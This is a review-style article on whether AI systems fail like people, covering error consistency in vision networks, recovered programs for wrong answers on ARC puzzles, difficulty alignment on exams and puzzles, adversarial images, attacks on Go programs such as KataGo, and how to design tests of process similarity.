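In the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The researchers compared the people with 16 convolutional networks, which process an image by applying the same small filters all over it, and with another network, CORnet-S. One experiment used 1,280 pictures of objects with the surface texture of a different object.

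On these pictures, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S did no better than ResNet-50, at 0.066, although its developers had modelled it on the primate visual system and presented it as the best current model of that system. AlexNet, a much older network from 2012, reached 0.080. But CORnet-S and ResNet-50 agreed closely with each other, with a κ of 0.711.

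In all three experiments with altered pictures, the networks' errors were more consistent with each other than people's were, even though the networks' designs varied a lot. This may be partly because they had all learned from the same collection of photographs, ImageNet. A network built to resemble the brain made nearly the same errors as one that was not, so judging a network by its design can be misleading.

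Klein and colleagues later tested how reliable such numbers are. They used data from a larger 2021 study that had compared 52 models with people on 17 kinds of altered image, and resampled it thousands of times to see how much the scores varied. The gap between people and machines was reliable, but many of the differences between models were not, and every model's margin of error overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. With 400 images, the margin of error for κ spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, and images hard enough to keep accuracy near 75 per cent.

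### Matching images by human difficulty

Robustness studies use distorted images to measure how far a model's accuracy falls, but the same images can also show whether models and people fail on the same pictures. Different distortions are hard to compare, because a given amount of blur has no obvious equivalent in contrast or noise. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) therefore measured each distortion by its effect on people. They reused the human data from the 2021 study, which had four participants in each condition.

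For each condition, they converted accuracy to log odds and calculated

Δ = (mean log odds, distorted − mean log odds, undistorted) / standard deviation, undistorted

On undistorted pictures, the mean log odds of a correct answer were 2.14, or about 89 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If everyone scored 70 per cent on a blurred set, their log odds would be 0.85, which is 4.6 standard deviations below that mean, so Δ would be −4.6. A noisy set with the same Δ counts as equally hard, though the pictures look quite different.

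A clustering method sorted the conditions into four groups: about as easy as undistorted pictures, moderately harder, much harder, and practically unrecognisable. In the last group people were guessing, and their errors had little in common. Xu and colleagues left this group out of their comparison with models because agreement between two sets of guesses cannot show how either system sees. Some earlier studies had included such images in their averages.

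They tested 31 models from three families: convolutional networks, vision transformers, and vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. In both groups they compared, people agreed with one another more than with almost all the models. Convolutional networks' errors were more humanlike than those of vision transformers on the moderately hard images, but less humanlike on the much harder ones. Vision-language models matched people well on both. A study that pooled all its images could therefore rank either convolutional networks or vision transformers as more humanlike, depending on how many of the much harder images it included.

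Matching the images by human difficulty does not equalise the models' accuracy, however, and κ depends on the accuracy of both people and models. Vision transformers had the lowest κ on the moderately hard images, where they were often more accurate than the other models, so part of their apparent difference from people may come from that extra accuracy. Similarly, a convolutional network that recognises almost nothing in a heavily blurred picture will have a κ near zero whatever features it uses. With four people per condition, the broad comparison between people and models is more reliable than the ranking of model families, and much more reliable than the rank of any single model.

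The two measures sometimes gave different results. When the contrast was very low, people mostly recognised the same pictures but gave different wrong answers when they failed, presumably because too little was left in the picture to suggest any particular object. Milder distortions more often led several people to the same wrong answer, and some models gave that answer too. Those models may have been using some of the same visual features as people.

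### Finding a rule that produces the wrong answer

Error consistency reduces every answer to right or wrong. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tried to work out what rule each wrong answer came from. They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows usually two to five examples of one coloured grid turning into another. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, filling in the answer cell by cell. There are no options to choose from, so people can make many different errors.

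In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the odd one out, which becomes red. In the first two examples, the odd shape is also the one furthest to the right, but in the third it is not. In the most common wrong answer, the rightmost shape is red and the rest are blue.

The search for such rules begins with a short program that solves the puzzle, written in a small programming language with 160 basic operations, such as rotating a grid or finding the most common colour. A person had already written the programs for half of the 800 puzzles, and LeGris and colleagues had a language model write most of the others. They then gave a version of Gemini the puzzle, the correct program and one wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that answer. The limit was two, four or eight lines, and Gemini made five attempts at each limit.

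Other software applied each set of changes, deleted any lines that no longer affected the result, and ran the new program. It kept the program only if the output matched the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells on all but the smallest grids. This check meant Gemini's suggestions didn't have to be trusted. Earlier researchers had similarly explained children's arithmetic mistakes as small bugs in a correct procedure, but they had to list the possible bugs by hand.

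The human answers came from an existing collection of attempts at the puzzles by more than 1,700 people. LeGris and colleagues removed blank grids, copies of grids in the puzzle, and answers within two cells of being right, which were probably slips of the mouse. This left 7,402 wrong attempts, and the search found a matching program for 49.1 per cent of them. On the puzzles with programs written by people, the share was slightly over half. An exhaustive search through more than 16 million single-line changes to those programs matched only 25.8 per cent. Many human errors are therefore more than one small change away from the right rule.

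LeGris and colleagues gave the same 400 puzzles to two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B from Alibaba and GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort. The table covers only those puzzles.

| Solver | Accuracy | Wrong answers matched by a program | Extra shortening of the program | Matched errors whose rule fits some examples but not all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 52.4% | 13.9 points | 22.1% |
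| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 14.7 points | 33.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 15.3 points | 33.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 21.1 points | 19.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 24.5 points | 14.7% |

### Rules that are too simple or fit only some examples

The fourth column needs explanation. Deleting unused lines shortens a program whatever answer it has to produce, so LeGris and colleagues repeated the procedure with correct answers as a control. The programs for people's errors were 19.1 per cent shorter than the correct program, and the control programs were 5.2 per cent shorter. The difference of 13.9 percentage points is the shortening associated with wrong answers.

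In one puzzle, the correct program tries eight rotations and reflections of a pattern and picks the one that agrees with the surrounding cells. Two of the common wrong answers came from always applying the same transformation, which made 14 lines of the program unnecessary.

People and models both tended to adopt rules that were too simple. In GPT-OSS-120B, this tendency grew as the reasoning effort fell, which suggests that the model adopts a simpler rule when it can search less. People don't fully fit that trend, because they shortened the rules the least even though two of the model settings were more accurate. But a difference of one or two points means little, because a different version of Gemini produced the programs for people's errors and the human data include second and third attempts.

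The other shared tendency was to adopt a rule that explains only part of the evidence, like the rule about the rightmost shape. LeGris and colleagues connect both tendencies to satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting a good-enough solution instead of looking for the best. The evidence for partial rules is narrower than the evidence for simplicity. For about three quarters of the human errors that the search matched, the matching program solved none of the examples exactly. About 2 per cent matched rules that solved every example and differed from the official rule only on the new grid, so those answers were arguably as valid as the official one.

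People's partial rules fitted the first examples on the screen about twice as often as the last ones, as if people had formed a rule early and stopped checking. GPT-OSS-120B showed a similar preference over the full set of puzzles, most clearly at high effort, but Qwen did not. LeGris and colleagues point out that puzzle designers may put the simplest examples first. A rule that misses a later complication would then still fit the early examples, and the pattern would come from the order of the examples.

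The most common type of error was also the same for people and all the models. The solver did the right kind of thing but based it on the wrong feature, such as an object's position instead of its shape. This accounted for 45 per cent of people's matched errors and between 43 and 64 per cent of the models', depending on the model and its effort. A language model sorted the errors into types, and it chose the right type 85 per cent of the time on test cases with known answers.

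### What a recovered program can show

A program that reproduces a wrong answer is a hypothesis about the rule the solver applied. Usually more than one program reproduces the same answer, with a median of two for each human error that the search matched. To check how much this matters, LeGris and colleagues altered correct programs to create 148 wrong answers, so they knew which program had produced each one. When they allowed changes to three lines, the search reproduced all but one of the answers. But it recovered the actual program in only about two thirds of cases, and otherwise found a different program with the same output. Buller's objection about the two formulas applies here too, since only one of the programs can describe what the solver did.

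Even the right program would not show how the solver found the rule. One person may have seen it immediately, and another only after rejecting five others. LeGris and colleagues suggest adding response times and eye tracking for people, and perhaps the written reasoning of models, though these measures have problems of their own.

The search also tends to miss rules that are more complicated than the correct one, because it can replace or remove lines but not add any. It failed to match about half of the human errors, and some of those may come from such rules. The finding that people oversimplify therefore applies to the errors the search could match, and nobody knows whether it holds for the rest.

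### Similar mistakes, different puzzles

Although people and models made similar kinds of mistakes, they tended to make them on different puzzles. LeGris and colleagues compared success rates across the 400 puzzles with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two solvers find the puzzles hard in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and each model setting, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between pairs of model settings. Three of those six pairs compare GPT-OSS-120B with itself at different levels of effort, which makes the upper end of that range less surprising. It would also help to know how closely two separate groups of people agree, since chance variation in people's success rates lowers any correlation.

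LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors on the same puzzle, using the operations that the recovered programs had added or dropped. The classifiers' AUC was between 0.68 and 0.77 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium and low effort, settings at which it was less accurate than people. For the two settings that were more accurate than people, the AUC was between 0.57 and 0.63, which was not reliably better than guessing.

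The evidence that stronger models err like people is thin. The comparison covered only the 56 puzzles on which people and every model setting had made a matched error, so it left out all the puzzles that only people or only models got wrong. Those 56 puzzles produced 144 distinct errors from people, and 112 and 128 from the two stronger settings. The classifiers also used only how often each operation occurred. Even so, some differences were visible. Programs for the models' errors added arithmetic operations in 10 to 16 per cent of cases, compared with about 5 per cent for people, while people more often left out a single step of drawing or colouring.

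Agreement about difficulty is also weak outside ARC. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed more than 20 models exam questions with the correct answers and asked how hard each question was. The real difficulty was known from candidates' results, and more than 300 students had tried each of the medical questions. The models' estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the real difficulty, and the best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.44. The models agreed more with one another than with the students' results. Asking them to imagine being a weak, average or strong student had inconsistent effects, though averaging the estimates from all of these versions raised the correlation to 0.35.

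Li and colleagues also calculated how hard the questions were for the models themselves. They treated each model as an exam candidate with an ability θ, gave each question a difficulty β, and fitted both to the pattern of right and wrong answers with the formula

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

This has the same form as the Elo formula, with the question as the opponent. The difficulties they obtained matched the difficulties for students even less closely than the models' estimates of difficulty had. Many questions that students found hard were very easy for the models, and a question that nearly every model answers correctly gives no information about what models find difficult.

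People and models agreed slightly more on word puzzles. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with 10,000 human solvers per puzzle on the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, in which players make words from a small set of letters. The rank correlation between difficulty for people and the models' miss rates was 0.28 to 0.42. Much of this correlation could arise because rare words are hard for both people and models.

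### When the order of difficulty is reversed

The sharpest difference between what is difficult for people and what is difficult for models appears in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of short questions that are meant to be easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Four people answered each of 315 candidate questions using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. Eighteen recent models answered the 136 questions that remained after checking.

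People scored lowest on mathematical and rule-following questions, at 76 per cent correct, and highest on questions about images, at 84 per cent. The models had the opposite order, from 98 per cent in mathematics to 83 per cent on images. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest categories.

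Most of the human errors seem to have been slips. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three people out of four left one out or added one. People would probably do better with more time or a reason to check, while extra reasoning helped the models much less with images than with text.

The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions may have exaggerated the reversal. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. In a category where models rarely fail, a writer may need a long or fiddly question to make one fail, and people will find that question tiresome too. For counting, an ordinary picture may be enough. People's low scores in logic and mathematics may therefore partly reflect the kind of question needed to make a model fail.

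People and models also answered different sets of questions, because the final set included only questions that at least three of the four people had solved. Kelly and colleagues therefore compare only the order of the categories, not the percentages. The five models used to select the questions showed the same order on all 315 candidates, so the difference between the sets does not explain the reversal, though the selection itself might.

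Some errors by people and models still look alike. When a question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. In about 8 per cent of their wrong answers, the models likewise accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of an altered puzzle. These errors resemble the Einstellung effect.

The models' errors also overlapped. Kelly and colleagues wrote each question in four closely related versions, and in one set about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version caused 78 wrong answers, while the other three caused 11 in total. For a question like that, asking a second model to check the first would often fail to reveal the mistake, even with a model from a different company.

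## Does a humanlike process bring humanlike failures?

When models from different companies fail the same question, they may be processing it in similar ways. By the same reasoning, an AI that solves a task through the same steps as a person, with the same representations and limits, should fail on the problems where the person fails. It should also avoid mistakes that no person would make, which is one reason for wanting humanlike AI.

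A perfect copy of the human process would fail as people do, almost by definition. Real AI systems share only part of that process, and a failure may arise in the other part. Suppose a person and a program both add columns of figures by the school method but make different mistakes. The person sometimes forgets a carry, which the program never does, and the program gets nine-digit totals wrong because it can store only eight digits. The chess memory program CHREST is a real example. It matched grandmasters on ordinary positions but far outdid them on partly randomised boards, where it lacked whatever limited them.

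A shared failure does not prove a shared process, because the problem may be hard for any solver, or a network may have learned the mistake from human data. Maia, a chess network trained on human games, predicts many human blunders without the explicit calculation that a player may have got wrong.

### Robust networks and humanlike errors

Most experiments on this question measure robustness, which is how well a network's accuracy holds up on unusual or deliberately altered inputs. A robust network may not fail on the same inputs as people. Suppose people misidentify 10 of 100 altered pictures. Network A misidentifies 10 different ones, while network B misidentifies the same 10 as people and 20 more. A is more robust, with 10 errors to B's 30. But A's error consistency with people is −0.11 and B's is 0.41, so B's failures are more like people's.

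Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 vision networks with more than 425,000 human judgements of how similar pictures are. They called a network aligned with people if it represented pictures as similar when people judged them similar. One of their measures of alignment was the share of picture triplets for which the network and people agreed on whether the first picture was more similar to the second or the third.

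Their theory predicted an odd relation between alignment and few-shot learning, the ability to learn a new category from a handful of examples. In the theory, a teacher describes a new object by answering triplet questions. The student represents the world differently, so each answer is wrong from the student's point of view with probability ε. Each answer then provides

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

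bits of information. If teacher and student agree on 90 per cent of triplets, this comes to 0.53 bits per answer. At 70 per cent agreement it is 0.12, and at 50 per cent it is zero. At 10 per cent it is 0.53 again, because a student who knows that most answers are wrong can reverse them all. Few-shot learning should therefore be best at very high or very low alignment and worst in between, which gives a U-shaped curve.

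The networks' few-shot performance and their accuracy on three sets of unusual images both roughly followed this shape. The table shows average accuracy for groups of five networks, chosen by how closely their similarity scores correlated with people's.

| Alignment with people | Photographs that fool most networks | Paintings, toys and other renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
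| Closest to average | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Lowest | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

Comparing these groups exaggerates the effect of alignment, because some networks are better than others overall. When Sucholutsky and Griffiths corrected for accuracy on ordinary photographs, the correlation between robustness and a network's distance from average alignment was between 0.11 and 0.24, which accounts for at most 6 per cent of the variation in robustness. For learning from a single example, the figure was about 20 per cent.

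The theory also fits the data less closely than the U shape suggests. It puts the lowest point at 50 per cent agreement, but the statistical test measured distance from the average network, which may agree with people more often than that. All the networks in the BEiT family had very low alignment but were good at few-shot learning, so the left side of the U may partly reflect how that family was trained. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. The success of some poorly aligned networks supports the claim that it is not necessary. That it is often sufficient is harder to establish by comparing existing networks, because they differ in many other ways.

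Adversarial attacks are a harsher test. They search for a tiny change to an image's pixels that makes a network misclassify it. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) attacked 144 networks and compared their accuracy under attack with their scores on 105 benchmarks. Some benchmarks compare networks with brain recordings or human behaviour, and others measure performance on difficult images. An earlier version of the paper covered 118 networks and 106 benchmarks and reached much the same conclusions.

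Average similarity to human behaviour explained 6 per cent of the variation in accuracy under the weakest attack and practically none under the two stronger ones. Similarity to brain recordings explained 9 per cent under the weakest attack and 3 per cent under the strongest. Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better. Networks did better under attack if they responded to textures much as a visual area of the brain does, or if they classified objects by shape more than by texture. But the behavioural benchmarks, many of which measure error consistency on altered images, often correlated negatively with robustness to the stronger attacks, so behaving like people on such images apparently gives a network little protection.

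The findings about shape and texture need some caution, because 105 benchmarks and three strengths of attack give 315 correlations, and some will be high by chance. Some of the networks had also been trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. This could have produced both the robustness and the more humanlike use of shape, without one causing the other.

### Training on human judgements

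Researchers can test cause and effect better by making a network more humanlike and measuring what changes. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, using a method called AligNet. They started with existing human answers to an odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and choose the one that doesn't belong. They adjusted a large vision model, the teacher, until the similarities it computed between pictures approximated both people's choices and their uncertainty. They then used the teacher to generate answers for a huge number of new triplets and trained other networks to reproduce those answers.

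Before this training, one of the networks placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background. Afterwards it placed them near other animals. The researchers also collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. On triplets of broadly different things, the networks' agreement with the majority choice rose from 36–57 per cent to 66–69 per cent. A single person agreed with the majority of the others 62 per cent of the time. The networks could exceed that because they had learned to predict the most popular answer, as the chess models do.

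Every network also became more accurate on the photographs that fool most networks, by up to 9.5 percentage points, and learning from a single example improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. These results are better evidence than a correlation across hundreds of networks, because they compare each network before and after alignment. But some of the benefit may have come from the teacher's general ability rather than from the human judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared an AligNet model with an unaligned one and found that people agreed more with AligNet where the two differed. That comparison covered only similarity judgements, so it doesn't show what caused the gain in accuracy on the difficult photographs.

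These robustness tests did not measure whether the remaining errors were ones people make. Muttenthaler and colleagues hope that future work can "learn from human knowledge without adopting human imperfections". Some imperfections may be easier to avoid than others. A network can learn that lizards are animals without acquiring a human memory limit. But if it represents lizards and newts as similar because people do, it will presumably make the humanlike mistake of confusing them more often than it confuses a lizard with a plant.

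### Network features that the brain lacks

Neuroscientists often call a vision network brainlike if its activations predict how neurons respond to the same pictures. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, also tested whether the neurons' responses predict the network's activations. The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region that helps to recognise objects. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the pictures included 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, cars and faces, and 300 more of the same objects as outlines, drawings and other variations.

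The best networks predicted about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' units much less well. This gap is less likely to be due to recording too few neurons, because when the researchers compared two monkeys, each animal's neurons predicted the other's about equally well.

A network can therefore pass the usual test while much of it has no known counterpart in the brain. For example, a network might have 100 units, of which 40 carry the same information as the neurons and 60 respond to something else. The 40 are enough to predict the neurons' activity, but an image that disturbs the other 60 could cause the network to make a mistake that a person wouldn't.

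The study did not test this possibility with images designed to disturb those units, but the possibility is consistent with a related finding by the same researchers. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025) reports that the units best matched to the brain were better than the worst-matched units at predicting people's and monkeys' success at telling objects apart.

The mismatch can be reduced. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, added a training penalty that controlled how a network spread the variation in its activations across dimensions. The share of that variation that could be predicted from neurons rose from 12 to 29 per cent. But the activations also came to vary along fewer dimensions, which may have made them easier to predict from almost anything. Prediction in the usual direction, from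 network to neurons, got worse. The researchers call this loss modest, but their combined score implies that the share of the neurons' variation predicted from the network fell from roughly half to a third. They did not test whether the network's failures changed.

### Small changes that also fool people

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran the most direct test of shared failures in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used one standard network and three adversarially trained versions of it to compute small changes to pictures of animals. Each change was meant to make the network that produced it misclassify the picture. People recruited online then saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or bird.

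The researchers measured the size of a change by squaring the change to each of the image's 150,528 pixel values, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Their largest changes had a size of 30, which is typically about 0.08 per value if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random changes of this size do not affect what people see.

Changes designed with the standard network hardly affected people either. But when the researchers used a network trained on attacks of size 3, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer named the original animal. The researchers could also aim for a particular wrong animal, and people picked it in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent expected from guessing. To cause the same disruption, the changes still had to be about twice as large for people as for a second network of the same type.

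These results support the argument from shared process better than the robustness studies do. Adversarial training removed many weaknesses that people don't have, and people turned out to share some of the weaknesses that remained. Recordings from the brain also support the argument. In *Adversarially Trained Neural Representations May Already Be as Robust as Corresponding Biological Neural Representations*, Guo and colleagues (2022) found that adversarial attacks disturbed the responses of neurons in monkeys about as easily as those of adversarially trained networks.

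The people in the experiment may not have been making errors. Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the category of the original picture, but if most people see a dog in the altered picture, it has arguably become a picture of a dog. The experiment also started from the network's weaknesses and tested whether people shared them. It would be just as useful to start from mistakes people make in ordinary life and test whether the same networks make them.

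### Superhuman Go programs and a simple trap

Go programs are the opposite case, since they play better than any person but can lose in ways an amateur would avoid. In Go, two players place stones on a grid and capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with search, which is measured in visits per move.

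Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a frozen copy of the program and learned which moves caused KataGo to make mistakes. The opponent won 97 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level. The same opponent loses to human amateurs.

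In the cyclic attack, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, then surrounds the ring that KataGo's stones have formed. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't take them. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it keeps estimating a high chance of winning for many moves after its position has become hopeless. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Extra search did not reliably fix the weakness, since the attacker could beat KataGo even at ten million visits per move. In chess, by contrast, Leela's search usually recovered the solutions that its last layers had dropped.

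Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the work of KataGo's developer, who had already added positions with the trap to the program's training games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they built a program around a vision transformer, in case the trap exploited a weakness of convolutional networks. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. In the games below, the defended programs used 65,536 visits per move.

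| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions with the trap (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The first two defences did work against attacks that the programs had already faced. Attacks also became harder. One attacker won 81 per cent of games against the program from the nine rounds when it used 512 visits per move, but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. Still, training the attackers often took only a small fraction of the computation used for the defended program. None of the programs met the researchers' standard of human robustness, under which nobody can lead a program into a game-losing blunder that a person would not make. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so later versions may defend better.

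Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same trap, with a different-sized ring or different stones inside it. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about the research, KataGo's developer also classed two of the newer attacks as cyclic. People find the variants about equally easy to handle, and a novice can learn the defence from a simple explanation. The programs learned to avoid one version and then lost to the next. This contrast is better evidence of a difference in process than the losses alone, because it shows that people and programs generalise differently from the same kind of example.

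The cause remains uncertain. KataGo's developer suggested that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large rings, but the vision transformer's losses count against that explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn about traps that neither side tries.

The Go results fit the argument from shared process, since programs that learn and search very differently from people also fail differently. But they do not show that a more humanlike program would be safe. Nobody can play thousands of games against a frozen copy of a human player, and a real player would start to adapt after the first loss. If researchers could attack people this way, they might find traps that work on people too, as Gaziv and colleagues did for human vision.

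### When a person checks the machine

People can use their own experience to predict humanlike failures, which is a practical advantage. A radiologist knows which scans are hard to read and can take extra care when a machine reads them. But a checker who finds the same scans hard may miss the machine's mistakes.

Error consistency gives an estimate of the size of this problem. Suppose a machine and a doctor each judge whether 1,000 skin growths are benign or malignant, and each is right 900 times. If their errors are unrelated, both will misjudge about 10 of the same growths. Geirhos and colleagues found an error consistency of 0.068 between people and a standard network on one set of pictures, and at that value the number is about 16. At 0.331, the value they found between two people on those pictures, it is about 40. Because there are only two possible answers, the machine and the doctor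 agree whenever both are wrong, so the doctor gets no warning of the mistake.

The more humanlike machine would also seem better to work with because it would disagree with the doctor 120 times instead of 168, although it is no more accurate and more of its errors go unnoticed. The calculation assumes that the doctor decides before seeing the machine's answer. A doctor who sees that answer first might be swayed by it and miss more errors of either kind.

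An unfamiliar failure is easier to recognise if someone is looking. Most people would notice at once if a program called a cat a dog, and an amateur Go player can see that the ring of stones is in danger. But people are unlikely to look for a failure they have never imagined. Go programs had been superhuman for several years before Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that exposed this weakness. Unfamiliar failures are also hard to notice when a system works too fast to follow or nobody checks its individual decisions.

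*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) cites studies in which people lost more trust in a system after unnatural mistakes and were more forgiving of mistakes that resembled human reasoning. These studies concern trust and do not establish which errors a checker would catch. But if people check a system less carefully when they trust it, their forgiveness of humanlike mistakes could make a humanlike system more dangerous.

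Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates tried to correct the worst errors automatically by adding two small classifiers to an image network. The first uses the network's probabilities to estimate whether its answer is wrong. If the answer seems wrong, the second estimates whether the mistake crosses an important boundary, such as the one between benign and malignant. If it seems to cross one, the system switches to the most probable diagnosis on the other side. On 1,512 images of skin growths, this reduced mistakes across the boundary by 34.1 per cent, from roughly 220 to 145. On images of prostate tissue, the reduction was 12.6 per cent.

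The paper calls these mistakes "non-human" but defines them by the boundary they cross, and it says people make some of them too. A dermatologist can mistake a melanoma for a harmless mole. The method therefore sorts errors by how much harm they could do, and it would work the same way whether or not the network's mistakes resembled a doctor's.

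## Designing a test of process similarity

To find out whether a network that makes the same mistakes as doctors does so through a similar process, researchers need a test in which a humanlike process would produce different behavior from the alternatives. Much of the advice on designing such tests comes from disputes about vision networks, but it applies equally to chess programs and language models.

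### State the rival accounts first

Before collecting any data, researchers should write down at least two accounts of how the system might do the task, and what each one predicts. Many comparisons of networks with people lack such accounts and report only a score. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) criticises this practice. Its main example is Brain-Score, a public ranking of more than 200 networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. Some of Brain-Score's data come from a study that compared photographs with line drawings to test how much recognition depends on shape. Brain-Score averages over these conditions, so a network's rank does not show whether it used shape.

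A good score can even come from a process that no animal uses. Members of Bowers's group trained a network on photographs in which a small patch of pixels indicated the category, and the network learned to rely on the patch. With some placements of the patch, the network's representations matched recordings from monkeys' brains as closely as those of networks trained on ordinary photographs did.

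Bowers and colleagues recommend controlled experiments, which change one feature at a time, and severe tests, which a model would probably fail if it were wrong in the relevant way. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a network that classifies objects as well as people do until the experimenters swap the relation between an object's parts, so that the part that was above is now below. People then change their answers but the network does not, which suggests it tracked only the parts. Bowers and colleagues think such tests are rare partly because reviewers and editors prefer papers that report similarities.

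Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, reply that researchers don't have to choose between benchmarks and controlled experiments. A controlled experiment can test a precise question, but it depends on its designers' assumptions and may miss what makes seeing hard in realistic conditions. A large set of natural images covers more, but may not distinguish one mechanism from another. They also argue that a failed test counts against only the network tested, because neural networks in general can implement any mechanism. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, add that any difference found between networks and people may not hold for later networks. For example, early networks relied on texture, while some newer ones rely on shape much as people do.

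In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues reply that they never proposed giving up neural networks. They add that controlled experiments also test predictions, but in a way that helps explain why a prediction succeeds. The second argument is the stronger one for a test of process similarity. A benchmark can help researchers decide which systems to examine, but it cannot replace an experiment designed to distinguish between two accounts.

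### Choose items on which the accounts disagree

Two systems that both do well on a test must agree on most of its items, so those items are no use for telling them apart. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes a hypothetical network that has to distinguish pets from wild animals. Owners often photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so the network could succeed by detecting the camera. It might then match people's answers better than a less accurate network that used the animals' features.

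Their remedy is to create images on which two models confidently disagree. Whatever people answer, they cannot agree with both models. To find an image that model A sees as a 7 and model B sees as a 3, the researchers start with random noise and repeatedly adjust it to raise a score. In its simplest form the score is

score = min(A's probability for 7, B's probability for 3)

If A gives the 7 a probability of 0.9 and B gives the 3 a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8. If B gives the 3 a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.1, no matter how high a probability A gives the 7.

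Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte applied this method to nine models trained on the same handwritten digits. Thirty people then judged 720 of the new images, 20 for each pair of models, along with 100 ordinary digits. The model that best predicted their judgements had learned what images of each digit tend to look like. Six of the others had learned only to assign labels, and two such models could confidently classify the same image as different digits when it looked meaningless to people. No model fully explained people's judgements.

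The method can distinguish only between models that researchers think to include. It doesn't require artificial images. In chess, researchers can use Einstellung positions, where a familiar move competes with a better one, if the rival accounts predict different moves.

### Give both sides fair conditions

People and machines may behave differently because of how they were tested. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows from linguistics the distinction between what a system knows (competence) and what it does on a particular occasion (performance). For example, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests they know something about gravity. They may drop their toys only because they can't control their hands well.

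Firestone recommends giving machines human limits where possible. When one team put a model of the human retina in front of several networks, the changes that made those networks misclassify a picture also misled people who saw it briefly. People can also be given a machine's limits. Some networks label certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People would not normally describe the patterns that way, but when they had to choose from a few of the network's labels, they agreed with it more often than expected by chance. Bowers and colleagues cite this study as one that drew a strong conclusion from weak evidence, and agreement above chance is a low standard.

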